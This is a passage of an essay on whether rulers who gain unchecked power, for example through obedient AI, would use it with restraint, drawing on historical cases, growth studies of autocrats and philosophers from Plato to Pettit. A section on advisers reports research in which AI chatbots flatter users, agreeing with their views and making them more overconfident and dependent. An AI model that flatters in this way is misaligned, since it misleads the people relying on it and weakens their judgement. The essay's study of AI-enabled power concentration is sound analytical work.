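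However, some of the cases Treisman classifies as mistakes include a voluntary surrender of power. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, believing he would preserve the Spanish dictatorship, but Juan Carlos helped to dismantle it. Treisman calls this a mistake because Franco misjudged his heir, but Juan Carlos's choice matters more than Franco's error to the question of whether powerful people ever hold back.

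These shares also don't measure how likely an autocrat is to step down, because Treisman studied only countries that became more democratic. An autocrat who held power until he died isn't in the sample unless democracy followed. The case list in Treisman's *Online Appendix* includes Bhutan, but it couldn't include kings who considered democratising and decided against it.

Rulers' mistakes may matter more to the constraint-removal argument than their choices do. A ruler's mistake leads to democracy only if someone can take advantage of it. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator, called a referendum on his rule in 1988 because he was sure he would win. When he lost, he demanded emergency powers, according to other members of his junta, and they refused. With an army of machines, he could have lost the vote and stayed in office. If most autocracies that became democratic did so through mistakes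 like his, then having a ruler whom nobody can refuse would remove the most common path to democracy.

### Marcus Aurelius and the rebel's letters

Rulers who kept their power and used it mildly are more relevant to this question than those who resigned. Marcus Aurelius, Roman emperor from 161 to 180, is the usual example.

In 175 Avidius Cassius, who governed much of the Roman east, declared himself emperor after hearing a false report that Marcus Aurelius was dead. His own soldiers killed him within months and sent Marcus the head. According to the historian Cassius Dio, Marcus refused to look at it, asked the Senate not to execute any senator who had joined the revolt, and had the rebel's letters burned unread so that he wouldn't learn whom he had reason to hate.

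Mercy was also sensible policy, because rebels are more likely to surrender if they expect a pardon than if they expect torture. But Marcus left unusual evidence of his motives in the *Meditations*, his notes to himself on how to behave. In them he warns himself not to turn into a Caesar or let the purple dye of office soak into him. He probably didn't write them for publication, so they are harder to dismiss than a speech.

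Marcus was not mild towards everyone. He spent years fighting the peoples north of the Danube, and the column that commemorates these wars shows Roman soldiers beheading prisoners and seizing women. In 177 a governor in Lyon had a group of Christians tortured and killed, and the church historian Eusebius writes that Marcus had confirmed the death sentence for those who wouldn't renounce their faith. Dio claims that Marcus wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, who lived on the Hungarian plain, but settled for a treaty because he had to deal with the revolt.

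If Dio is right, the revolt showed Marcus at his most merciful and also saved a people from him. It also shows that he was constrained, since a governor with a few legions could still try to replace him, and he needed the goodwill of the senators who commanded the others.

### Ashoka after Kalinga

Around 260 BC, Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent, conquered Kalinga on its east coast. In an inscription he had carved on rocks around his empire, he says that the war killed 100,000 people, that many more died as a result, and that he deported 150,000. He says he is filled with remorse and now thinks the best conquest is by *dhamma*, which roughly means moral conduct.

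As far as anyone knows, Ashoka fought no more wars of conquest after Kalinga, although he reigned for almost thirty more years and no neighbour was strong enough to deter him. His inscriptions describe the digging of wells, medical care for people and animals, and respect for all religions.

But Ashoka kept Kalinga, and no inscription mentions him sending the deported people home. He also kept the death penalty, though he gave the condemned a three-day delay before execution. In the passage about his remorse, he warns the forest peoples that he still has the power to punish them. The inscriptions at the two known sites in Kalinga leave out the account of the war, perhaps because the people there already knew what had happened.

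Nearly everything reliable about Ashoka's change of heart comes from Ashoka. His officials read the texts aloud to his subjects, so they were government announcements, and historians can't check them against an independent account. Buddhist legends are no help, since their authors wanted to make him as wicked as possible before his conversion and as generous as possible afterwards. (One of them nevertheless has the converted Ashoka order the killing of 18,000 members of a rival sect.)

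Ashoka told most of his empire that he had caused an enormous number of deaths and regretted it. That is an odd thing to invent, because a king who only wanted to look good could have boasted of his victory, as kings normally did. Still, he may have stopped conquering partly because there was little left worth the trouble.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Some people thought it should at least threaten to, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament.

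The monopoly began with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians. President Harry Truman then ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his permission, and told his cabinet that he disliked the thought of killing "all those kids". In 1946 his government proposed international control of atomic energy, though on terms that let America keep its bombs until inspections were in place. That year it also moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll off their islands to test bombs there.

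How much restraint this took depends on how many bombs there were. The estimates differ a lot. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives yearly totals, and the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare gives lower figures for the middle of most of those years:

| Year | Gartner | Weapons and Warfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | – |
| 1946 | 11 | – |
| 1947 | 32 | about 7 |
| 1948 | 110 | about 25 |
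| 1949 | 235 | about 50 |
| 1950 | 369 | at least 300 |

Even the higher numbers overstate what the country could have done. The early bombs weighed more than five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one. Soon after the war, the scientists who had assembled them were going back to civilian jobs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Few aircraft could carry the bombs, and Soviet fighters could shoot those down. Military planners knew how short of bombs they were. Their first systematic estimate of how many the country should have, made in September 1945, ran to hundreds, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

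Meanwhile, the Soviet army was large enough to overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and Congress controlled the money. So until about 1948 the United States held back from something it probably couldn't have done successfully. After that the option was more realistic and the restraint is more impressive, but its nuclear monopoly would last only another year or so. American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb was probably several years away.

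The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 shows that a government can be the only one with a terrible new weapon and not use it to conquer anyone. But Truman was constrained by voters, Congress, his own generals and the Soviet army, so the case doesn't show what one person would do with a weapon that had no limits.

### When restraint wears off

Nero became emperor of Rome in AD 54, at sixteen. He promised to respect the Senate, and he let his tutor Seneca and the guard commander Burrus run much of the government. When he had to sign a death warrant, he is said to have wished he had never learned to write. Later Romans remembered his first five years as a model of good government.

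Nero had his mother murdered in 59. Burrus died in 62 and Seneca withdrew from court. Nero then had his wife Octavia killed, and treason trials returned. After the great fire of 64 he had Christians burned alive, and after a real conspiracy in 65 he ordered many executions and forced suicides, including Seneca's. He killed himself in 68, after his armies turned against him.

This could mean that power slowly corrupted Nero, or that his mother and advisers had been holding him back and he behaved as he liked once they were gone. The early years were also less innocent than they looked. Nero's stepbrother Britannicus, who had a rival claim to the throne, died suddenly at dinner in 55, and ancient historians say that Nero poisoned him. In his essay *On Mercy*, probably written within about a year of Britannicus's death, Seneca praised Nero for never having shed a citizen's blood.

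Caligula's mildness ended sooner. When he became emperor in 37, he made a show of burning the papers that incriminated people in the deaths of his mother and brothers. Dio claims that he burned only copies and later used the originals against the people they incriminated. To anyone watching, the burning would have looked much the same as when Marcus Aurelius burned the rebel's letters.

Robert Mugabe became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980 after a war against white minority rule. He promised reconciliation and kept the white general who had commanded the other side. Less than three years later, he sent a special brigade into Matabeleland, where his main rival drew his support, and it killed thousands of civilians. Mugabe's early mildness may never have been a free choice, because in 1980 he needed white officers and farmers as well as foreign donors, and he had a rival to fear throughout.

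People often call a ruler restrained when he was restrained only for a while. If he later becomes a tyrant, the problem is worse when nobody can remove him than it was in Rome, which got rid of both Nero and Caligula. Suppose a mild ruler has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming a tyrant. The chance that he stays mild for 50 years is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 percent. Real rulers don't change at a fixed rate, and a man who has been kind for thirty years may be less likely to become a tyrant than one who has been kind for three.

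### Dangers that historians can't see

Every one of these rulers had something to fear, and the records may not show how much. A historian can't tell from the size of a king's army how many orders the king held back because he doubted his troops would obey. Leopold II might be remembered as a mild reformer if he had ruled only Belgium, where parliament limited his power, and not also the Congo, where it didn't.

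As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a fifth of rulers would treat people well even if they had nothing to fear. Historians study 100 rulers who seem to have had no serious rivals, but 40 of them faced some danger that left no trace, and fear of it kept all 40 mild. Of the other 60, a fifth, or 12, were mild by choice. The historians see 52 mild rulers and conclude that about half of all rulers can be trusted with unchecked power, when the true figure is a fifth.

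Hidden danger can also make rulers more violent. A ruler who looked secure but lived in terror may have killed people he would have ignored if he had felt safe, as some historians believe of Stalin. We don't know whether hidden danger more often restrained rulers or provoked them, so we can't assume that fewer rulers were good than it appears.

Mercy that calms a ruler's enemies could come from caution or kindness. Caution is a less likely explanation when restraint makes him less safe, or when the people around him beg him not to go through with it. Wangchuck's abdication is therefore stronger evidence of restraint without fear than Washington's resignation. Sulla's dismissal of his bodyguard would be strong evidence too, but he left many armed supporters nearby.

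### Who decides which rulers were good

The rulers in these stories are a biased sample, because somebody had to think them worth writing about. In Rome, the writers were mostly senators or their friends. Dio was a senator, and so was Tacitus, the main source for Nero. They cared more about whether an emperor executed senators than about how he treated slaves or foreigners. Marcus Aurelius did well by this standard and Nero did badly, but many ordinary people seem to have liked Nero. Suetonius reports that people put flowers on his tomb for years, and at least two impostors later attracted followers by claiming to be him.

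A ruler's friends exaggerate his mercy, as Seneca did for Nero, and his enemies exaggerate his crimes. After a dynasty falls, its successors have a reason to make its last ruler look like a monster. A ruler can also write the record himself, as Ashoka did, or keep his victims out of it. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the Lhotshampa because the refugees reached camps where human-rights workers could interview them. If Bhutan had been an empire too large for them to leave, outsiders might remember the king only for the elections.

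This could make the past look either kinder or crueler than it was, because cruel rulers are memorable too, while a dull king who left his villages alone for forty years may have given chroniclers nothing to write about. To work out how often rulers hold back, we would need a list of all the rulers who had little to fear, including the dull ones, with evidence about each that came from neither his friends nor his enemies. No such list exists for most of history.

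The cases rule out the claim that everyone with enough power to oppress people will use it to the full. Ashoka could have conquered more, Marcus Aurelius could have killed the rebel's friends, and Wangchuck could have stayed on his throne. But none of them was free of all constraints, and each harmed people outside the group he treated well. The cases show that a ruler with little to fear can hold back, but not whether one in two such rulers would, or one in fifty.

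## Is a benevolent dictator a reasonable hope?

Most of the rulers who held back either gave up their power or used it gently towards some people and harshly towards others. A *benevolent dictator* would keep unchecked power and use it mainly for the good of the people he ruled. If unconstrained rulers were likely to be benevolent, the constraint-removal argument would be wrong about where AI leads. Losing the constraints might even help, because nobody could obstruct a good ruler.

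### Plato's reluctant rulers

In *The Republic*, Socrates claims that cities will have no rest from evils until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. He wants more than wisdom to keep such rulers honest. They study for decades and take charge only at fifty. They own no land or gold and eat at a common table, so they have little to gain from robbing anyone. They would also rather study than rule. Socrates thinks a city does best when its rulers are least eager to rule, which would address the worry that the wrong people seek power.

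But these rulers have constraints. The law keeps them poor, and somebody has to make them leave their studies and take their turn in office. Plato seems to have stopped believing that rulers could do without such checks. In the *Laws*, a late dialogue, his main speaker says that even a man who knew the common good should come first would not put it first if he ruled without answering to anyone.

### Joseph II's coffins

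Several kings in eighteenth-century Europe read philosophy and said they ruled for their people's benefit. Frederick II of Prussia restricted judicial torture within days of taking the throne in 1740, and that autumn he published a book against Machiavelli's advice to princes. In December he invaded the Austrian province of Silesia, and he later admitted that he did it partly to make a name for himself.

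Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands alone from 1780 to 1790, is a better example because his good intentions lasted. He let Protestants and Orthodox Christians worship, freed serfs from personal bondage and opened a large hospital in Vienna. To save wood, he also ordered his subjects to bury their dead in sacks, dropped through a trapdoor in a reusable coffin. People were so angry that he withdrew the order. In 1790, when he was dying and Hungary was close to revolt, he cancelled most of his reforms there.

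The nobles who resisted Joseph also helped to defeat a tax reform that would have made peasants better off. So constraints protected people from some of his well-meant policies but also blocked others that would have helped them. With an army of machines, he could have imposed both the tax reform and his rule on coffins.

### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

Modern admirers of benevolent dictatorship usually point to Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Singapore's income per person rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation. His government housed most of the population in decent flats and kept its officials unusually honest.

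Lee's government also jailed opponents without trial. Chia Thye Poh, a socialist politician, was detained in 1966 and held for more than twenty-two years. Lee may have harmed a few people and helped millions, as an admirer can argue, but that would not have consoled Chia.

Lee was constrained too. Singapore had almost no natural resources, so he needed skilled workers and foreign companies, which could take their factories elsewhere. He also held elections. His party was in no danger of losing them, but the results could still change his policies. In the early 1980s he worried that educated women were having too few children, and in 1984 his government gave the children of graduate mothers priority for places at good schools. The party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 points in that December's election, and the government dropped the scheme the next year.

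Lee seems to have sincerely thought the scheme was good for Singapore. Singapore is therefore evidence that a powerful ruler can do well when he has strong reasons to govern well and people can still tell him he has gone wrong. It is much weaker evidence about a ruler without such reasons or critics.

### The argument that secure power improves people

The boldest recent case for optimism doesn't rely on past rulers at all. Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on LessWrong, considers one person in control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, that obeys him and tells him the truth. The argument runs roughly like this:

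1. Most people are basically good, in the sense that they wish others well more than they wish them ill.
2. People's behaviour, and in time their character, depends heavily on their circumstances. Danger and rivalry make people worse, while safety makes them better.
3. Secure power with an honest superintelligent adviser is the best circumstance anyone could be in. The ruler has nothing to fear, generosity costs him almost nothing, and he can learn the truth by asking.
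4. He would have decades or centuries to reflect, and people rarely bind themselves never to change their minds.
5. So his rule would probably turn out well, even if the early years were rough.

Herd reverses Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt, claiming that secure power "probably purifies". He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, though he is very unsure of these figures and says that a true sadist would produce a horrible outcome. He defends a single ruler mainly as less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons, and he would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

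Part of Herd's case is strong, because dictators have killed enormous numbers of people through ignorance, and better information would help prevent such deaths. He cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The chief slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that he crippled production in later years, and he killed himself when the fraud came out. A ruler with honest and very capable machines would be unlikely to cause a famine by accident.

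The claim that a ruler's character would improve has much less support. Herd says that psychology supports it indirectly, but nobody has studied a person in the position he describes. The payment experiments give some reason to doubt that safety is enough, since many leaders took the money even though they had nothing to fear from their followers.

### Replies to Herd

One reader summed up the essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that nearly everyone has desires they could satisfy by hurting somebody, and that being willing to do it is what makes a person bad. So a king who tortured people for profit was a bad man even if he took no pleasure in it. Herd replied that doing wrong for gain doesn't make someone a sadist, and that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose machines could make anything. This is a good answer for a ruler who wants goods that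 machines could make, such as rubber, but not for one who wants sex with people who don't want him.

In a debate with Herd, another LessWrong user pointed out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans, and that this didn't protect them. Herd thinks the settlers mistreated them because they wanted land, and that a ruler with galaxies to spare would have no such motive. The other user also suggested that a ruler rich enough to look after his favourite creatures might not choose humans, since he could make new creatures that suited him better.

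The most damaging comment was that comfort often makes people complacent, and that they tend to reflect and work on their characters when something in their lives has gone wrong. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for would probably not grow into a wise adult, and a grown man who did might not become wise either.

Herd could say that the ruler has centuries, so even a small yearly chance of asking hard questions about himself should be enough. But the ruler might do something else first. Suppose that each year he has a chance $e$ of asking his adviser to help him become wiser, and a chance $d$ of changing himself in a way that ends such curiosity for good, by adopting a dogma or ordering a machine to keep him contented. If he lives long enough, the chance that wisdom comes first is

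$$\frac{e}{e+d}$$

With $e$ at 1 percent and $d$ at 3 percent, the probability is one in four, and another thousand years would not raise it. Time helps only if chance is more likely to lead a ruler to wisdom than to the alternatives.

Herd replied that the ruler can make people's lives better without becoming wiser. He only has to tell his machines to do it, and a little more goodwill than ill will is enough for that. Herd may be right, but his reply gives up the most original part of the argument. If the ruler's character never improves, the case depends entirely on generosity that requires little sacrifice from him, which doesn't protect the people he hates.

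### Growth when a ruler dies

Economists have tested a narrower version of the hope, that strong rulers make their countries rich. They can't just compare growth under different rulers, because a recession can bring a ruler down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000.

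For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. If leaders made no difference, these changes should look like the ordinary ups and downs of the same countries. In fact their variance was 31 percent larger. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

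$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual size of yearly swings in growth (about 6 percentage points), $T$ is the five years on each side, and $J$ is the ratio of the variances, 1.31. This gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

For autocrats, the ratio was 1.62 and the effect 2.1 points, while Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. The effect was strongest among autocrats who had no political parties or legislature to constrain them.

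That is a large effect. If a country would grow by 2 percent a year under an average autocrat, its income would multiply by about 1.5 over twenty years. Under an autocrat one standard deviation above average, it would multiply by about 2.2. Under one equally far below average, income would fall slightly.

The results give no reason to expect an autocrat to be good. Removing the checks on a ruler seems to make a country's fortunes depend more on who rules, without making a good ruler more likely. Across all 57 deaths, growth was as likely to get worse as better, and the average change was almost zero. Some countries did far better once their ruler was gone. China grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, while Mozambique went from shrinking by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel to growing by 2.4 percent.

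### How many autocrats deserve the credit?

Jones and Olken showed that leaders matter in general, but didn't identify which ones were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution of each leader since 1950, using a method that economists developed to measure how much individual teachers raise test scores.

The difficulty is that growth jumps around for reasons that have nothing to do with the leader, and some countries grow quickly under everybody. A sensible estimate therefore gives the leader only part of the credit. In a simplified version that ignores growth under the country's other leaders, the leader's share is

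$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2 + 1^2 + 5^2/T}$$

where 1.5 is the spread of leaders' true effects, 1 the spread of lasting differences between countries, 5 the size of yearly luck (all in percentage points), and $T$ the leader's years in office. These are the values that Easterly and Pennings use in their simulations.

Suppose a country grows 3 percentage points a year faster than its region under one ruler. If he ruled for five years, the best guess is that he added 0.8 points, or 27 percent of the difference. If he ruled for thirty, the best guess rises to about 1.7 points, or 55 percent, but the 95 percent range still runs from roughly −0.4 to 3.7. Because that range includes zero, even thirty years of such growth would not prove that he had helped. Crediting Lee for Singapore's success runs into this problem, since he governed for so much of the country's early history that there is little to compare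 him with.

Among about 650 leaders who served for at least three years, Easterly and Pennings found only around 45 whose effect on economic growth they could distinguish from zero. Autocrats were no more common among these 45 than among the other leaders, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that even a large contribution is hard to detect. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who won elections, had the largest clear positive effect. The largest clear negative effect was that of General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on foreign sanctions that crippled the economy.

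Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, counted successes and failures among autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They called a ruler growth-positive if growth during his tenure was above average by a statistically significant margin, and growth-negative if it was below average by such a margin. By luck alone, 2.5 percent of autocrats should fall into each group. The study found that 3.3 percent were growth-positive, a difference that could easily be chance, but 6.8 percent were growth-negative, far more than luck would produce.

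Even autocrats who ruled during strong growth may not deserve credit for it. Rizio and Skali compared growth before and after these rulers took power and found no clear change, which suggests that their economies were already growing quickly. Growth did fall when autocrats with poor growth records took power.

The count of autocrats who hurt growth is less reliable than the count of those who helped it. Rizio and Skali's main test treats growth as equally unpredictable everywhere, so in a volatile country it will count some bad luck as bad leadership and some good luck as good leadership. The second error makes the shortage of autocrats who helped growth more striking. Rizio and Skali also counted every country short of full democracy as an autocracy, so many of these rulers faced courts, parties or parliaments.

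Rizio and Skali point out that growth figures can't distinguish a benevolent autocrat from one who promotes growth because he gains from it. The number of growth-positive autocrats therefore probably overstates how many were benevolent.

Growth is also a poor measure of how a ruler treats people. Deng Xiaoping presided over much of the boom that followed Mao's death, but in 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Augusto Pinochet's admirers praise the Chilean economy, but his police tortured thousands of prisoners. Even a kind ruler can fail economically because he is unlucky or badly informed, though AI could help keep him informed. The economic record is therefore good evidence against trusting strong rulers to be competent, but it can't show how many of them were kind.

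### Do dictators get worse with time?

Herd expects a ruler to improve over the years. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, proposed that rulers get worse. They found that long dictatorships were associated with slower growth, higher inflation and worse institutions, especially in young states and in Africa and the Near East.

The leader deaths that Jones and Olken studied don't show the same pattern. If dictators rule worse over time, a country should gain more from losing one who has ruled for thirty years than one who has ruled for three, but neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after his death. The sample included so few autocrats that Jones and Olken could have missed a moderate decline. Papaioannou and van Zanden's result has a different weakness, because dictators don't stay in power at random. Countries where one can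 rule for thirty years may have been likely to do badly anyway.

Papaioannou and van Zanden later gave two reasons why dictators might become worse rulers over time. One is the dictator's dilemma, in which a feared ruler gets too little honest information. The other is the "winner effect", a change in personality caused by repeated winning. A truthful AI could provide the missing information, but it is much less obvious that it could counter the change in personality.

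### Advisers that flatter

An honest machine could have told Stalin which plots his interrogators had invented. It wouldn't need to fear him or want his job, so it would lack the usual reasons to lie. Herd thinks a superintelligence would hardly ever flatter by accident, because anything that clever must be good at telling truth from falsehood. A ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it, and he would remember doing so.

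Research on existing chatbots gives some reason to doubt this. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that several leading assistants tended to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe. People sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one, and companies use such ratings to train these systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users far too readily, explaining that the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

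Flattery also affects how people behave. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). People tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as biased.

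So a ruler could end up with a flatterer without asking for one. Suppose he sincerely wants the more truthful of two advisers, tries both, and keeps the one that seems to have better judgement. If he judges as these participants did, he will often keep the flatterer and believe he chose the honest one. These were short conversations with ordinary people, and developers may learn to train flattery out of their systems. But a ruler who owned the developer could have the system retrained whenever it annoyed him.

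If an honest and persuasive AI adviser can talk almost any ruler into governing well, it is doing most of the governing, and people should worry about the adviser's values more than the ruler's. One of Herd's critics noted that an AI could lead a ruler towards Confucianism or Christianity as easily as towards the broadly liberal views that Herd expects.

### The One Ring

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a project that controls the most powerful AI to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its wearer enormous power and corrupts him. He suggests that power corrupts mainly by cutting people off from the pressure to behave well. Nobody knows how to make a person reliably good. Instead, people rely on a society in which everybody depends on others of roughly equal power, and he thinks this dependence shapes what people want as well as what they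 do.

If he is right, Herd has left something out of his list of good circumstances. A person with a secure job and kind friends is safe, but her friends can still stop inviting her to dinner. She may behave well partly because she is safe and partly because she could lose their company. Nearly everyone who has had that safety has also had such friends, so ordinary life can't show which of the two makes people behave well.

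Herd expects the ruler to hear plenty of criticism, including from people who call him a buffoon, and to ask his adviser whether they have a point. But Lee's critics could also vote against his party. An AI adviser could have told him in 1984 that his schools scheme was unpopular, and perhaps he already knew, but he gave it up after they voted.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately presents only one side, and he acknowledges that a single project might still be the best option. He wants anyone who chooses it to keep its dangers in mind, since people with good intentions rarely imagine themselves abusing power.

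### Mill's passive people

Some philosophers object to benevolent dictatorship even when it works. John Stuart Mill makes the best-known objection in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He assumes for the sake of argument that the despot means well, and observes that the despot would need to be all-seeing to govern a whole country properly. He then asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

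Mill thinks people ruled by a benevolent despot would be passive. People develop their minds by using them on things that matter, and hardly anyone will think seriously about public affairs if his thoughts can have no effect. Mill expects this passivity to spread from politics to the rest of life, until people care only about their private comforts. He even thinks that in an advanced country a good despotism does more damage than a bad one, because people relax far more under it.

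Mill also considers a despot who allows a free press and open debate. Sooner or later the public will disagree with him. If he gives way, he is no longer a despot, and if he doesn't, he will have to silence people or live with permanent opposition. This argument is weaker against a ruler with machines, who could allow complaints and ignore them indefinitely.

A defender of the good despot can reply that people could still exercise their minds in other ways, such as doing science, raising children, writing novels or running the local football club. Most voters in a large democracy also have almost no influence on national policy, and they don't all become dull. Singapore's schools produced some of the world's best mathematics students under a government that tolerated little opposition.

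Mill made an exception for peoples he considered barbarians. In *On Liberty*, he defended despotism over them, provided that it improved them. If despotism could develop people's abilities in India, he needed a reason why it couldn't do so in England. His reason was that peoples at an early stage had to learn obedience first. That belief was also convenient for him, since he worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years and helped to run an empire.

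The reply about football clubs works only if people are really allowed to run them. AI makes this harder, since a benevolent ruler could always have a machine do the job better. He would have to let people make mistakes that he could easily prevent, and Joseph II lacked that kind of restraint, regulating even funerals.

### Pettit's kind master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher known for his work on domination, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave has to watch his mood, and she can act only with his permission. For Pettit, being free means that nobody has that kind of power over you.

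The queen whose machines obey only her has never closed a newspaper, but an editor with a story about her family would probably still think twice before printing it. She might not even know that editors were holding back, because her advisers could truthfully tell her that nobody had complained.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who measure freedom by what people are actually able to do, disagree with Pettit. They think the master's power makes the slave less free only to the extent that he is likely to interfere, so if he is certain never to interfere, she has lost no freedom. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that if mere power is enough to make people unfree, nobody has ever been free, because in any democracy enough of your neighbours could join together and do what they liked to you.

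Pettit can answer that neighbours would have to agree, and that laws and habits make this difficult, while the queen only has to give an order. Carter and Kramer are right that a small risk is better than a large one, but nobody could be certain about the queen for as long as she lived. So even someone who cares only about likely harm has a reason to want what Pettit wants.

A benevolent ruler could try to meet the objection by limiting her own power, for example by ordering her machines to disobey any future command to close a newspaper. If the order held, she would no longer be unconstrained. Herd thinks that a ruler with secure power is unlikely to make permanent commitments, because they would reduce her freedom. He finds this reassuring, since she can then outgrow her early mistakes. But the same reluctance would stop her from protecting her subjects against her own later change of heart.

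### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worries about what would guide such a ruler. He imagines a future in which a few people, whom he calls the Conditioners, can shape everyone else's minds and values however they choose. Because the Conditioners would see moral beliefs as something they produce, they could no longer treat any moral belief as an authority over themselves.

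The Conditioners would still have to choose somehow, and Lewis thinks they would act on whatever they happened to want. Those wants would come from heredity, digestion or the weather, and some might be kind. But a Conditioner would have no reason to follow his kind impulses over his cruel ones except that they felt stronger that day. Lewis doubts that history holds a single example of a man who abandoned traditional morality, gained power and used it well.

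One reply is that a ruler can have the power to change people's values without giving up his own. A parent who knows she could raise her children to believe almost anything still thinks it would be wrong to raise them as thieves. People who reject inherited morality also don't usually act at random. Many keep most of it, and some reject a part because it was cruel, as Mill did when he argued for the equality of women.

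Lewis's argument is stronger against a ruler who can also change himself. Herd expects most people who reflect to end up near a liberal concern for everyone's welfare, because he thinks this follows from what they already want. But if the ruler can edit what he wants, his existing wishes no longer determine where he will end up. On a bad day he could decide that pity is a weakness and have a machine remove it, and afterwards he would not want it back.

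A ruler who refused to make such changes would be treating part of his morality as something he had no right to alter, and Lewis would trust such a person more. Many inherited moralities also teach that nobody should have unchecked power over everyone else, so a ruler who took one of them seriously might feel obliged to give up his power.

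## How strong a claim about motives does the argument need?

Some rulers with unchecked power might use it kindly, and a few might give it up. Such cases would refute the constraint-removal argument if it depended on every such ruler choosing tyranny. But its proponents may be making a weaker claim, which is harder to refute and also supports weaker conclusions.

### Five versions of the premise

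| Claim about unconstrained rulers | What follows if it is true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every one would be a tyrant | Tyranny is certain | One unconstrained ruler who treated people well |
| Most would be tyrants | Tyranny is likelier than not | Good evidence that fewer than half would be |
| Enough would be to make the risk unacceptable | People should try to stop anyone from becoming such a ruler | Evidence that tyrants would be very rare, or that stopping them is more dangerous |
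| One in a line of successors would be | Tyranny comes sooner or later | Evidence that some ruler would probably end the line first |
| Motives don't matter, because unchecked power is itself wrong | Such rule is wrong even if nobody suffers | A better moral argument |

Someone who stops claiming that every ruler would be a tyrant also has to weaken the original conclusion that lasting tyranny follows, perhaps to "tyranny is too likely to risk". 80,000 Hours seems to have roughly this in mind, since it writes only that concentrated power "could lead to tyranny".

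Very little depends on the claim that most rulers would be tyrants, though it sounds like a natural compromise. If 40 percent of unconstrained rulers would be tyrants, giving someone unconstrained power would be reckless, even though that person would probably not be a tyrant.

The claim that unchecked power is itself wrong rests on moral arguments, like Pettit's about the slave with a kind master, so no experiment or historical evidence could refute it. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict what a ruler will do. It is grounds for objecting to the queen whose machines obey only her, but not for inferring that her subjects will end up in prison camps.

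80,000 Hours also worries about rulers who mean well. A small group would have a narrower range of values than a whole society and might never question them. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A Roman who wanted everyone to flourish might still have kept slavery forever. This worry is about rulers' judgement more than their motives, so evidence that they are kind wouldn't answer it.

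### Planning for a knave

The idea that people should prepare for bad rulers even if most are decent is old. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume reports a maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. Otherwise, he says, people have no security except the goodwill of their rulers, which is no security at all. The economists Farrant and Paganelli call this the classic statement of worst-case thinking in political economy. Yet Hume thinks the maxim is "false in fact", and finds it strange that it should still be "true in politics".

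He explains this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains most men, but a man who does something shabby for his party can count on its approval. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves most of the members, the assembly acts as if none of them were honest. These are good reasons to distrust a parliament, but they don't apply to one man who holds all the power. Nobody can outvote him, so if he is honest, his government may be too.

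At the end of the essay, Hume gives a better reason to fear a single ruler. The members of one large assembly are probably about as able and virtuous as those of another, because individual differences average out. A king's power belongs to one person, who may be more or less ambitious or capable than the last, so no fixed amount of royal power is right for every king.

Hume's knave is also a limited villain. He wants money and office, and a clever constitution can use those wants to control him. Hume thinks this is why the House of Commons had not taken over the whole government. It controlled the crown's money and could have demanded one power after another in return, but too many of its members wanted posts the crown could give. Nobody could manage an unconstrained ruler this way, because he wouldn't need anyone to give him a post.

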